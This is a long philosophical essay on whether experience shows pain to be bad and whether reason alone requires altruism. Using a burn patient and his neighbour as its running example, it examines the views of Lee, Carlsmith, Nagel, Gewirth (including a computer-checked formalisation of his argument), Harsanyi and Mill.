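Lee asks readers to imagine an exercise: heating a skillet on a medium flame for three minutes, pressing a hand against it for several seconds, and considering what the experience is like. A vivid memory of a burn should do just as well. He then asks whether anyone having exactly that kind of experience would be having a bad one, and whether anyone who knew what it was like would be in a position to know that it was bad. Lee does not expect the exercise to convert a committed sceptic. He treats a "yes" to both questions as a reasonable starting point, and he spends most of his paper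 asking whether any argument forces people to give it up.

If the answers are right, they bridge the gap between "is" and "ought" in at least one case. Lee thinks that someone who knows what the pain is like can infer "something bad is happening to the patient" directly from "the patient is in pain", without the premise that pain is bad. The obvious objection is that the argument is invalid without that premise.

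His reply depends on a distinction between logical and epistemic entailment. One claim logically entails another when their form alone guarantees that if the first is true, so is the second. It epistemically entails another when anyone who knows the first and grasps the concepts involved is thereby in a position to know the second. "The ball is scarlet" does not logically entail "the ball is red", because an inference of the form "this is F, so this is G" is not valid without an extra premise. But anyone who knows that the ball is scarlet, and has both concepts, can know that it is red. Nobody concludes from the need for an extra premise that there is a deep gap between being scarlet and being red, so the same need does not show that there is a deep gap between pain and badness.

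This reply seems correct, but it only removes an objection and does not show that the step from pain to badness is like the step from scarlet to red. To show that, Lee relies partly on an imagined person he calls the hedonic invert, whose burns hurt exactly as much as other people's but who concludes from that very feeling that the experience is good. Philosophers have defended the possibility of perfectly rational people who think it permissible to kill for fun, but as far as Lee knows, nobody has defended the possibility of a perfectly rational invert. Lee thinks this is because the invert has evidence that settles the question and draws the opposite conclusion from it, like someone who decides from the way a scarlet ball looks that it is green.

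The invert seems unusually confused, but there are other explanations. It is hard to imagine someone who feels a burn as other people do and does not want it to stop. If the invert wants it to stop, then calling it good conflicts with the invert's own attitudes, and someone who thinks value depends on attitudes would also expect this to look irrational. The nihilist is a better test. A nihilist who burns a hand will scream and run for cold water, and may still maintain that nothing is good or bad. Lee has to say that the nihilist also fails to draw a conclusion that the evidence settles, yet the nihilist seems much less confused than the invert. Lee answers that philosophical arguments sometimes lead people to deny obvious things, such as the existence of tables. That could explain the nihilist's mistake, if there is one, but it is not independent evidence of a mistake.

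Lee does avoid Hewitt's difficulty about contradiction, because he does not think that "pain is bad" is true by definition. On his view, nihilists are mistaken but not talking nonsense. He suspects that the claim is an unusual kind of conceptual truth, because people can fully grasp the concept of pain only if they can have certain experiences.

Pleasant pains, such as the burn of a hot chilli or the ache of a deep massage, complicate this view. Lee replies that if they are good, this is still at least partly because of how they feel. Perhaps only the complete character of an experience determines its value, not its painfulness alone. Lee can keep his own thesis with this reply, but it could weaken the badness claim, which is supposed to hold "whatever else is true" of the experience. The problem is limited, because the badness claim is about suffering, and someone enjoying a chilli is not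 suffering.

### "Feels bad" and "is bad"

One objection is that a burn might feel bad without being bad, just as a straight stick looks bent in water. On one of the two readings Lee distinguishes, the objection means that pain represents something as bad, perhaps wrongly. To test this, he imagines someone who discovers that a demon has been producing all of their experiences. They would conclude that there had never been a red tomato in front of them, but not that their pains had never been bad. This is a good argument that the badness associated with pain, if there is any, belongs to the pain itself and not to something the pain represents.

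The objection could also mean that "feels bad" only means "is unpleasant", which describes an experience without evaluating it. Lee accepts that the meanings differ but still finds it plausible that an experience makes someone's life worse because it is unpleasant. Hewitt thinks people use "bad" for both the feeling and the evaluation because the feeling gives the moral concept its content. The shared word is weak evidence for this, since people also call eggs and cheques bad, and nobody supposes that these have a common quality that explains what badness is.

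Others doubt that people know their own suffering well enough to draw conclusions from it. Delon's *Strangers to ourselves* uses a broadly Nietzschean critique of evaluative attitudes to argue against realism about the value of suffering, and Lee counts Delon among the philosophers who appeal to the fallibility of introspection. Lee replies that his thesis is about what follows from the way pain feels, not about how accurately people report it. Still, people must know how a burn feels before they can use the thesis to learn that it is bad. This is probably not a serious obstacle for severe pain, because people may misjudge a burn's intensity or location but rarely mistake a serious burn for something pleasant.

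It is also unclear what introspecting badness would involve. A patient who attends to his burned palm can pick out the heat, the throbbing, the unpleasantness and the urge to pull away. If asked to find the badness as well, he might not know what to look for. Hewitt would say he has already found it, because the unpleasantness is the badness. Lee has some sympathy for the idea that people can introspect value, but notes that most philosophers think people can introspect only facts about the mind. His own thesis doesn't require people to introspect value, since the patient can introspect the pain and then conclude that it is bad.

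Lee also cites Guy Kahane's argument that someone who does not know how pain feels is not in a position to know that it is bad. A doctor who had never felt pain could trace every nerve involved and predict exactly what patients would do to avoid it, and still seem to be missing something. This supports the idea that experience matters to moral knowledge, although the doctor could presumably take other people's word that pain is bad. It does not show that people experience badness itself.

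### Access to a further property

In *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that people are directly acquainted with it. Direct acquaintance is supposed to be awareness so immediate that the experience cannot differ from how it seems. He argues that people still would not learn from such acquaintance that pleasure is good. He writes about pleasure for convenience, but his argument applies equally to the badness of pain.

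If non-naturalists are right, badness is a further property beyond the natural features of a burn. Acquaintance with the burn tells the patient what it is like, which is a natural fact. If the further property disappeared, or belonged to eating bricks instead of to pain, the burn would feel the same and the patient would still believe that it was bad. His acquaintance with the pain therefore does not acquaint him with the further property. Carlsmith imagines a nihilist who agrees that pleasure feels good, and that nobody can be wrong about this, but points out that he never said that pleasure *is* good. The comparison with the lemon fails for the same reason, because non-natural goodness, unlike brightness, is by definition not a feature of the experience.

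A non-naturalist could insist that people are acquainted with the further property as well. Carlsmith replies that this is a much bigger claim, and that it gives pleasure and pain no special standing. In his example, Phoebe has firmly refused to enter a machine that would give her pleasant but false experiences, but a well-meaning neighbour drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell sees this and has a strong intuition that it is wrong, however much pleasure she gets. If people can directly detect non-natural value, it is hard to see why Wendell could do so in his hot bath but not when he sees what the neighbour does.

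*Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value* (Stern 2016) examines at length the idea that acquaintance gives special support to beliefs about the value of pleasure and pain. Carlsmith reports that Stern considers and rejects several ways to defend this idea. The bibliography *Introspective hedonism* collects work on the view that people can know the value of pleasure and pain directly by introspection, including two more recent papers by Martin Dimitrov, *Direct acquaintance with intrinsic value* (2024) and *The evaluative qualia theory of pleasure and displeasure* (2025).

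Naturalists seem better placed. If badness is unpleasantness, then anyone acquainted with the unpleasantness of a burn is acquainted with its badness. Carlsmith replies that this argument depends entirely on whether the two are identical. Hewitt supports the identity with a theory about where people get the concept of badness, and nobody can check such a theory by attending to a burn. Wendell could accept that he is acquainted with the pleasantness of his bath and still ask why he should equate pleasantness with goodness. Answering him would require a philosophical argument, and he has no direct acquaintance with its conclusion. Carlsmith also suspects that disputes among naturalists are often verbal, since they all agree that unpleasant experiences exist and may only be arguing about what to call "bad".

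I think this is a strong objection to any argument from acquaintance alone to value. Sinhababu replies with a separate argument that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. He analyses the good as whatever should please every possible being that has moral feelings. He thinks a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, and accurate when it resembles its object, as "vroom" resembles the sound of an engine. Only pleasure resembles pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everyone. The step about resemblance is doubtful. Fear of a bear is appropriate because the bear is dangerous, not because the bear is afraid. Even if the argument works, it relies on a theory of accuracy to connect pleasure with goodness, so Carlsmith is right that introspection does not make the connection.

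The objection has less force against Lee, who does not define badness as unpleasantness and thinks that his thesis fits poorly with non-naturalism. He offers the skillet as evidence that pain entails badness, not merely that pain is unpleasant. He still has to explain how anyone detects this entailment. Lee says that people can reasonably believe that one set of facts settles another without knowing why, as most people do about particles and tables. But it is very hard to describe a case in which the particles are exactly the same and the table is missing, whereas nihilists seem able to describe a burn that feels exactly like the skillet burn and is not bad. So Lee's thesis rests on a judgement about what is conceivable once a person has the feeling of pain clearly in mind. That brings him close to intuitionists such as Audi, who think that adequate understanding is enough to justify belief.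 Lee adds that understanding pain adequately requires knowing how it feels.

Carlsmith thinks consciousness and value may be puzzling in related ways. If consciousness is not physical, it is unclear how a physical mouth could reliably report it, just as it is unclear how anyone could reliably report non-natural value. A solution to the puzzle about consciousness might also solve the one about value, but he sees no reason to expect that solution to favour beliefs about pleasure and pain over Wendell's belief about Phoebe.

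### Reaching other people's suffering

The patient can attend only to his own burn, but Sinhababu argues that what the patient learns from it also applies to his neighbour. When the patient looks at a lemon, his experience of yellow is bright, and anyone who has exactly the same experience is also having a bright one. By the same reasoning, anyone who has exactly his pain is having a bad experience, including the patient himself if he has the same pain next year. This seems right so long as other people's experiences are like his, which hardly anyone seriously doubts. It is less clear which animals have such experiences, but the argument applies to any that do.

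This doesn't answer Nagel's patient, who grants that the pain is bad for his neighbour but doesn't see how that gives him a reason to act. Attending more closely to his own burn is unlikely to help, because the feel of a burn does not seem to show whether it is bad only for the person who has it or also makes the world worse. Lee favours the view that whatever is bad for someone also makes the world worse, but this is an extra assumption, which believers in retribution reject.

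Lee also finds it attractive to combine realism about the value of experiences with the view that other ethical truths depend on people's attitudes. The neighbour's pain would then be bad whatever anyone thought of it, while any obligation the patient had to relieve it might depend on attitudes. This would make the claim that suffering is bad more secure than the principle of altruism.

Sinhababu tries to get from value to action by analysing concepts. An act is better, other things equal, to the extent that it helps bring about a better state of affairs, so it is better to relieve the neighbour's burn than to leave it. But he says that his analysis does not connect moral concepts with reasons or motivation. The patient can therefore agree that helping would be better and still ask what reason he has to help, which is the question the principle of altruism is about. Sinhababu also cannot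 fall back on Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, because his own argument from disagreement discredits intuitions of that kind.

Hewitt goes furthest, arguing that anyone who aims at something other than the greatest total balance of good over bad in everyone's experience arbitrarily ignores some of the good or bad that exists. If the same quality is present in both beds, it seems arbitrary to care about it in only one of them. But Carlson's objection to Nagel applies here too, since an egoist can say that the quality gives a reason only to the person who feels it.

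Another approach is to consider what attitudes the patient would have if he really understood his neighbour's pain. *Suffering is bad* (Gularte, 2023) argues that nobody who fully understands suffering, including what it is like, can value it for its own sake, whether it is their own or someone else's. This argument has an advantage over appeals to acquaintance because it does not require anyone to detect a further property of badness. However, it assumes that a limit on what people can value shows something about what is valuable. Sadists also seem to be counterexamples. A defender can reply that a sadist either does not fully grasp the victim's pain or enjoys something else, such as power. That is probably true of many sadists, but if no possible case could count against the claim, "full understanding" seems to have been defined to make it true. Even if the claim holds, the patient may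 be unable to value his neighbour's pain and still be indifferent to it.

Colin Marshall's account rules out indifference more directly. In *Compassionate Moral Realism*, he understands badness in terms of what anyone in touch with a thing would be averse to. Being in touch with something takes more than true beliefs about it. The patient may know that his neighbour's burn is severe, but if he feels nothing, he is not in touch with the pain, whereas someone who feels compassion is. Sinhababu, citing an earlier paper by Marshall, similarly says that empathy is accurate to the extent that the other person has the same experience. On this account, the patient's indifference is a flaw in his grasp of reality as well as in his manners, which is more than Gularte's claim would establish.

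The account assumes that nobody can be in touch with a pain without sharing some of its unpleasantness. But an experienced nurse who stays calm may seem to understand a patient's pain better than a distressed visitor does. The aversion must also be to the neighbour's pain. A patient who asks for earplugs because his neighbour's groans upset him is averse to his own distress. Some realists will object that the definition has the explanation backwards, since people who are in touch with pain are averse to it because it is bad.

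The patient may also admit that he is missing something about his neighbour and prefer to go on missing it. Marshall can persuade him only if people have reason to be in touch with the suffering around them, even when this is unpleasant and they gain nothing else from it. Even if the patient does feel compassion for his neighbour, it may still be partial. A parent who is in touch with both the pain of their own child's mild burn and the pain of a stranger's severe one will be averse to both, but it does not follow that they will, or should, give the last painkiller to the stranger.

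## The view that reason alone requires altruism

Gularte and Marshall hoped that anyone who fully grasped the neighbour's pain would also care about it, but the patient can reply that he would rather not grasp it. Rationalists try to rule out this reply by starting from something the patient already accepts, such as that his own burn gives him a reason to take a painkiller. They argue that he cannot consistently accept this and deny that he has a reason to relieve his neighbour's pain. If they are right, egoism is a mistake in reasoning, and nobody needs Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence to refute it. Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth argued this way, and the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to lead to a similar conclusion from assumptions about rational preference.

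### Nagel's parallel between the future and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel begins with prudence. Suppose a nurse is going to change a burn patient's dressing tomorrow, and it will hurt. The patient has a reason to ask today for a painkiller for tomorrow, even if he feels no wish for one now. Nagel explains this by saying that the patient sees the present as one time among others that are equally real, so a reason he will have tomorrow already counts. Nagel thinks the patient is also one person among others who are equally real, so other people's reasons should count for him too.

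An egoist can accept the case of the dressing but reject the parallel with his neighbour's pain, because tomorrow's pain will be his own. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity is supposed to make this difference seem less important. But if it matters less that tomorrow's pain will be his, he may have less reason to care about it without having any more reason to care about his neighbour's.

Nagel's main argument therefore relies on a distinction between two kinds of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, he thinks every reason falls under a principle of this form: for every person p and event A, if A has feature R, then p has a reason to promote A. If R is "relieves someone's pain", the reason is agent-neutral, and everyone has the same aim. If R is "relieves p's pain", the reason is agent-relative, because R mentions the person whose reason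 it is, and each person has a different aim. Egoists believe only in agent-relative reasons. Applied to the patient and somewhat simplified, Nagel's argument is:

1. I am one person among others who are equally real.
2. So whatever I can judge about myself as "I", I must also be able to judge impersonally, as a fact about a certain person, without using the knowledge that he is me.
3. When I judge that I have a reason to relieve my pain, I accept a justification for relieving it, and this can move me to act.
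4. So the impersonal judgement that this patient has a reason to relieve his pain must be able to move me in the same way.
5. If his reason is purely agent-relative, the impersonal judgement cannot move me until I add that he is me.
6. So if I accept purely agent-relative reasons, I am not really treating myself as one person among others who are equally real.
7. So all reasons are agent-neutral, and my neighbour's reason to relieve his pain is a reason for me too.

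Nagel calls the failure in step 6 practical solipsism. An ordinary solipsist believes that no other minds exist. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper describes practical solipsism as the view that one is more real than others.

The argument depends on Step 4, that the impersonal judgement must move me as the first-person one does. But the two judgements may describe the same fact without having the same effect on what I do. A traveller who knows that her train leaves at noon may sit reading until she notices that it is almost noon *now*. That thought makes her get up, though she doesn't believe that other times are unreal. Similarly, an egoist may need to know which patient he is before he reaches for the tablets, without believing that the other patients are less real.

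Nicholas Sturgeon raised the best-known objections in 1974. *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas 2026) reconstructs them, including an example from baseball. A man may believe that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second, and the belief may move him if he knows that he is the runner, even if the reason is purely personal. To deny this, Nagel must assume that anyone who takes the impersonal standpoint ignores who he is. Nagel must also assume that a judgement moves people only if they recognise it as about their own reasons or can infer something about their own reasons from it. Together, these assumptions imply that no impersonal judgement can move anyone. Even the judgement that everyone has a reason to relieve the pain in the next bed would move no one, because someone who ignores who he is cannot conclude "so I have a reason". Agent-neutral reasons would then fail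 the test Nagel uses to rule out agent-relative ones.

A defender could reply that the thinker may know that he is somebody, but not who he is. Agent-neutral reasons would then pass the test and agent-relative ones would fail. But this only tests whether a reason applies to everyone, and egoists never said that theirs did.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, presents Nagel's central idea more simply. Suppose someone who is tormenting a stranger is asked how he would like it if a stranger did the same to him. According to Nagel, he would resent it as well as dislike it, and resenting it involves thinking that his dislike gave his tormentor a reason to stop. To his tormentor he is just some person, so he must think that any person's suffering can give others a reason. This argument probably works on most people who call themselves egoists, but it does not work on someone who would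 fight off a tormentor without thinking that the tormentor had any reason to stop. Such a person would be strange, but I don't see a contradiction in his outlook.

Thomas tries to revive Nagel's conclusion without relying on claims about motivation. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about everyone's experience and controls everyone's actions. The observer has no reason to favour person A over person B. If the observer then became A, Thomas argues, it would learn nothing, because it already knew exactly what it was like to be A, including A's sense of being A and not B. So "I am A" is not new information that could give anyone a reason to favour A.

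An egoist can accept all of this and deny that his reason ever depended on new information. He thinks it was always a fact that A's pain gives A a reason and gives B none, and that the observer could know this without being either of them. Thomas also says that the observer treats A and B equally only because it has no reason to do otherwise, which is not the same as having a reason to help them both. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail, but the Stanford entry suggests that Nagel may have abandoned his argument too soon.

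### Nagel's retreat

Nagel weakened his position in stages. In the book, he defended the view that only agent-neutral reasons are acceptable, which would rule out giving a child extra weight just because the child is one's own. In a later postscript, which Korsgaard quotes, he says the argument shows only that "there are objective reasons corresponding to all subjective ones", where "objective" means agent-neutral and "subjective" means agent-relative. On this weaker view, the neighbour's burn gives the patient a reason to help, but the patient may have further reasons to look after himself.

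By the time of the 1979 lectures, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Nagel had given up the weaker view as well. Someone who badly wants to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether he does. Korsgaard thinks Nagel was responding to one of Bernard Williams's criticisms of utilitarianism. Williams argued that people's projects and attachments make them who they are, and that a theory that counts only shared values leaves them too little room to lead their own lives.

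Nagel still thinks that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, because sufferers do not choose to want it to stop. If you and a stranger are both injured, the stranger's pain is much more severe, and there is only one dose of painkiller, he says you should give it to the stranger. But he no longer thinks that refusing would be inconsistent, and he admits that in arguing for the impersonal badness of pain he is "somewhat handicapped by the fact that I find it self-evident". This brings him close to the intuitionists.

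He does point out that the alternative sounds odd. An egoist with a headache has to say that he has a reason to take an aspirin but that there is no reason for him to have one. The egoist can explain why this sounds odd, though, because he believes in reasons for particular people to do things but not in reasons for things to happen that are not reasons for anyone in particular. The Stanford entry notes that someone could reasonably reject the second kind of reason.

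Rachels examines several arguments against egoism from Nagel's work and finds that all but one fail utterly. The exception is an appeal to introspection. When I attend to my own pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on its being mine. Rachels thinks this provides some grounds for rejecting egoism. If so, the grounds come from experience and not from reason alone, and they face the same doubts as other claims to introspect value.

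Korsgaard makes a different objection, that Nagel treats all reasons as reasons to promote something. Not all reasons seem to work this way. For example, everyone may have a reason not to assault people without having a reason to reduce the number of assaults by others. So even if the patient had to accept that some reasons are the same for everyone, he might accept only a reason not to burn his neighbour, and not a reason to relieve the burn.

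### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Gewirth starts from less than Nagel does. His *Reason and Morality* (1978) doesn't assume that other people's reasons count, only that a person acts for purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the argument sympathetically. In outline:

1. I act for a purpose that I consider worth achieving.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
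3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that all agents have the same right.

A burglar considers his burglary "worth achieving", so the phrase does not mean morally good. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced choice, and well-being includes life, health, food and shelter. Gewirth concludes that everyone should respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires people to help others who cannot secure these goods for themselves, when they can do so without comparable loss. The patient would therefore have to press the call button for a neighbour who could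 not reach it. But agents have these rights because they act, not because they suffer, so the argument does not support the badness claim.

Each step of Gewirth's argument states what an agent must accept from her own point of view, so he is not trying to derive "ought" from "is". The argument depends most on step 4, which moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. According to the encyclopedia, an agent who did not claim the right would be accepting that others may leave her without freedom and well-being, which no agent can accept. But an agent can refuse to accept a loss without thinking that other people have a reason to prevent it. A chess player who needs her queen will do everything she can to save it, but she doesn't think her opponent has any reason to spare it.

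Whether I must grant you the right that I claim for myself depends on what "ought" means in step 4. It might mean "ought, given *my* purposes". The chess player can say that, given her purposes, her opponent ought to leave her queen alone. She must then admit that, given her opponent's purposes, she ought to leave the opponent's queen alone, but she can still take that queen. Similarly, the patient can agree that his neighbour has as much ground as he does for claiming a right, and still see no reason to respect that right.

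Alternatively, "ought" might mean that other people have a reason not to interfere with me, whatever their own purposes are. The move to all agents then works, because if my being an agent gives you such a reason, your being an agent gives me one. But step 4 then no longer follows from the earlier steps. An egoist needs his freedom and will fight for it, but he does not think anyone else has a reason to let him keep it. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*.

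Gewirth calls the claim in step 4 prudential and the claim in step 6 moral. He thinks that generalising the first claim is enough to produce the second, but on the prudential reading, generalising only produces more prudential claims. I think this objection succeeds. Beyleveld (2011), one of Gewirth's leading defenders, acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* that Gewirth's claim has met "widespread scepticism".

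### What a computer check of Gewirth's argument shows

In October 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a version of Gewirth's argument that a computer can check. They wrote it for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2019) explains how it works.

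They used higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties as well as individuals, to combine two more specialised logics. One is José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of obligation, which can express conditional obligations such as "if you break a promise, you ought to apologise". The other is David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on the context. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if, like "I am here now", it is true in every context in which someone could use it. This definition of validity suits Gewirth's argument because each step is supposed to hold for any agent who thinks it through.

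Gewirth's own premises were not enough for a valid proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply or spell out several more:

- Being an agent is an essential property, so anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is also an agent from everyone else's.
- If a state of affairs is possible, it ought to obtain on the condition that it is necessarily good for some agent.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
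- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.
- Freedom and well-being are possible for every agent but not guaranteed.

With these additions the proof works, and an ordinary laptop can verify it in under a second. A companion program, Nitpick, looks for models, which are small imaginary situations where all the axioms are true. It found one with a single individual and two possible worlds, so the axioms do not contradict each other.

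The check shows that anyone who accepts the axioms and definitions must accept the conclusion. This is useful because philosophers had argued for decades about whether the argument was valid, and a missing premise is easy to overlook in an informal argument. The check does not show that the axioms are true, that every agent must accept them, or that they capture what Gewirth meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not trying to defend Gewirth.

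The encoding also makes it easier to find the disputed step. In symbols, the premise about goodness is roughly

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ)),

where φ is a state of affairs, a is an agent, ◇ means "possibly", □ means "necessarily" in a sense based on Kaplan's logic, and O(φ | ψ) means "φ ought to be the case, given ψ". "Good" applies to a particular agent, but "ought" does not. The premise therefore goes from what is good for me to what ought to be the case, without saying for whom. This is the move that the egoist rejects in step 4.

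The commented source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, describes this premise as "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far". It also calls the obligation instrumental, which suggests that it depends on the agent's purposes, but the formula does not specify whose purposes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they fixed some minor issues in Gewirth's argument. The repair may be logically minor, but it assumes most of what an egoist would dispute.

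The file contains proofs of two versions of the conclusion. In the weak version, each agent can truly say, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." In the strong version, added in April 2019, it is true from each agent's standpoint that *every* agent has this right. Only the strong version requires the patient to grant his neighbour anything. Its proof is almost line for line the same as the weak one, but it is about an arbitrary individual instead of "I". The patient therefore derives his neighbour's right from a premise about goodness that already applies to everyone, rather than by generalising from his own right.

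The premise about interference is also odd. Because it works in both directions, it implies that if the burn alone makes well-being impossible for the neighbour, then someone is interfering with him. This would help the argument by removing the difference between harming people and failing to help them, but people don't ordinarily think that every misfortune is someone's interference.

### Harsanyi's theorem

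In 1955 Harsanyi proved a result about how to combine different people's preferences into one moral ranking. He considered prospects, which are options that may lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. In one version, the theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They rank all the prospects without going in a circle. No outcome is infinitely better than another. And if someone prefers one prospect to another, they still do when each is combined with the same chance of some third prospect.
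2. The moral ranking of an impartial observer satisfies the same axioms.
3. The ranking satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the observer ranks them equally. If someone prefers one prospect and nobody prefers the other, the observer ranks the preferred one higher.

The axioms make it possible to represent each person's preferences with numbers, called utilities, so that a risky prospect is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi proved that the observer's ranking must then be a weighted sum of these utilities:

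V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where every weight w can be a positive number. The observer may start out with no view about adding up utilities, and the assumptions lead to a sum anyway.

Suppose there is one dose of painkiller, and the utilities are as follows:

| Option | Patient | Neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes the dose | 0 | 0 |
| The patient takes it | 4 | 0 |
| The neighbour takes it | 0 | 10 |
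| They split it | 2 | 5 |

They could also toss a coin for the dose. The patient's expected utility would be half of 4, or 2, and the neighbour's would be half of 10, or 5. Each is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and splitting the dose, so the observer must be too. The observer values the coin toss at the average of the values for the patient taking the dose and the neighbour taking it, and so must value splitting the dose at that same average.

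This rules out many rankings that are not sums. Suppose an observer who cared about equality multiplied the two utilities. Splitting would be worth 2 × 5 = 10. Giving the whole dose to either person would be worth 0, so tossing the coin would also be worth 0. The observer would prefer splitting to tossing, although both patients are indifferent between the two. Applying the same reasoning to other prospects leaves only weighted sums.

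If both weights are 1, giving the dose to the patient is worth 4 and giving it to the neighbour is worth 10, so the neighbour should have it. If the patient's weight is 3 and the neighbour's is 1, the values are 12 and 10, and the patient should keep it. The theorem permits both rankings, so it doesn't establish universal benevolence, which requires equal weights. Harsanyi got equal weights by adding a separate assumption of impartiality.

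Equal weights are also meaningful only if a unit of utility is worth the same for both people. If all the neighbour's utilities were multiplied by ten, they would represent the same preferences, but his weight would have to fall from 1 to 0.1 to keep the observer's ranking the same. Amartya Sen objected that utilities represent preferences and may not measure how well off anyone is. For the same reason, the theorem does not support the badness claim. If the neighbour wanted to suffer as a penance, relieving his burn might lower his utility.

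An egoist can satisfy nearly all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose the patient ranks prospects only by his own utility, giving himself a weight of 1 and his neighbour a weight of 0. His ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility. It also satisfies the first part of the Pareto condition, because if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, he is too. It fails only the second part. The neighbour gets 10 if he takes the dose and 0 if nobody does, while the patient gets 0 either way. The Pareto condition therefore requires the patient to prefer that the neighbour take it, but the patient is indifferent.

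So the argument depends on the second part of the Pareto condition, which already contains a concern for others. It counts a benefit to the neighbour as an improvement even when nobody else gains. A person who accepts it as a guide to what he has reason to do has accepted a weak form of the principle of altruism. An egoist like the one Broad describes could instead accept it merely as a claim about which outcomes are better.

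The theorem does add something to this weak concern. Someone might help his neighbour whenever he lost nothing by it, but never accept any loss to himself. Harsanyi's assumptions rule this out, because they imply that the neighbour's weight is a definite positive number. If it is 0.1 and the patient's is 1, the neighbour's gain of 10 counts for only 1 and does not outweigh the patient's loss of 4, but a gain of more than 40 would. A person who cares about others only when he loses nothing must therefore give up one of the other assumptions.

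Suppose two patients equally need a single dose of a drug, and an observer is indifferent about which of them gets it. The axioms that Harsanyi applied to moral rankings then imply that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving the dose to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing the coin seems better because it gives both people a fair chance. If he is right, a reasonable moral ranking need not satisfy all of these axioms.

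### Whether unavoidable premises are enough

Nobody can consistently accept the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion, but validity alone doesn't settle whether a person should accept the conclusion or reject a premise. An egoist who is sure that his neighbour's pain gives him no reason to act can treat each derivation as a proof that one of its premises is false. This doesn't make the derivations circular in any simple sense, since the premises of every valid argument jointly guarantee its conclusion. Proofs in geometry persuade people because the axioms seem obvious before anyone knows what follows from them, whereas the crucial premises in the arguments for altruism seem doubtful to egoists for much the same reason that the conclusions do.

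Defenders reply that an argument needs no further support if nobody can avoid accepting its premises. Alan Thomas's chapter *The possibility of altruism* classifies Nagel's method as transcendental argument, which means working out what else people must accept, given something they cannot seriously deny. Gewirth's defenders make the point most directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that, strictly speaking, Gewirth shows only that rational agents must *believe* that all agents have rights, not that all agents have them. It denies that this makes any practical difference, because all agents have as good a reason as possible to follow a principle that they must all logically accept.

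A critic could object that a belief may be unavoidable and still be false. This is true, but it applies equally to the basic laws of logic, and few people think it is a good reason to stop relying on them. If denying altruism really meant giving up acting for any purpose, it would be unreasonable to ask for a better justification of altruism.

The reply works only for premises that people cannot avoid. "I act for a purpose" is probably one, since anyone who tried to deny it would be acting for a purpose. But an egoist can act while denying that what is good for him ought to be the case from everyone else's standpoint. He can also believe that other people are fully real and still be indifferent to benefits that go only to them. Nagel, Gewirth and Harsanyi therefore do not show that reason alone requires altruism.

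Their arguments work better against people who are not complete egoists, which is nearly everyone. Most people resent cruelty, think that others sometimes have a duty to leave them alone, and would prefer a stranger's pain to stop if this required no sacrifice from them. A patient who would press the call button for his neighbour when it was no trouble already accepts the part of the Pareto condition that egoists reject. If he also accepts Harsanyi's other assumptions as a guide to his own choices, he has to accept some sacrifice when his neighbour's need is great enough.

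## The view that ordinary evidence can support moral claims

Some philosophers think that observation can count for or against moral claims, even if it never proves them, much as it does for medical claims. An egoist can avoid the conclusions of Nagel's, Gewirth's and Harsanyi's arguments by rejecting a premise. Someone who doubts a medical claim can also reject premises, but this becomes unreasonable after enough trials.

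### Mill's proof

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill admits that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, but he thinks that there can be evidence for one. People show that an object is visible by seeing it. Similarly, he says, their actual desires are "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that something is desirable. By happiness he means pleasure and the absence of pain, so his argument bears on suffering as well. In outline:

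1. Each person desires their own happiness for its own sake.
2. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
3. So the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.
4. People desire nothing else for its own sake, except as a part of happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

Moore objected to the move from 1 to 2 because "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, answers that Mill treated desiring a thing as evidence of its value, much as seeing a thing as red is evidence that it is red, and was not defining "desirable" as "desired". As Orsi explains in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, this defence assumes that whatever people desire appears good to them in some way, and that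 appearances are normally some evidence of how things are. Such evidence can be misleading. Orsi also doubts that desire is the *only* evidence of value. Even if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might be other evidence against it.

On this reading, the burn patient's desperate wish for the pain to stop is some evidence that the pain is bad for him. However, the second assumption is close to Huemer's principle that people may trust appearances until they have reason to doubt them, so Mill's evidence depends more on intuitionism than he would have liked.

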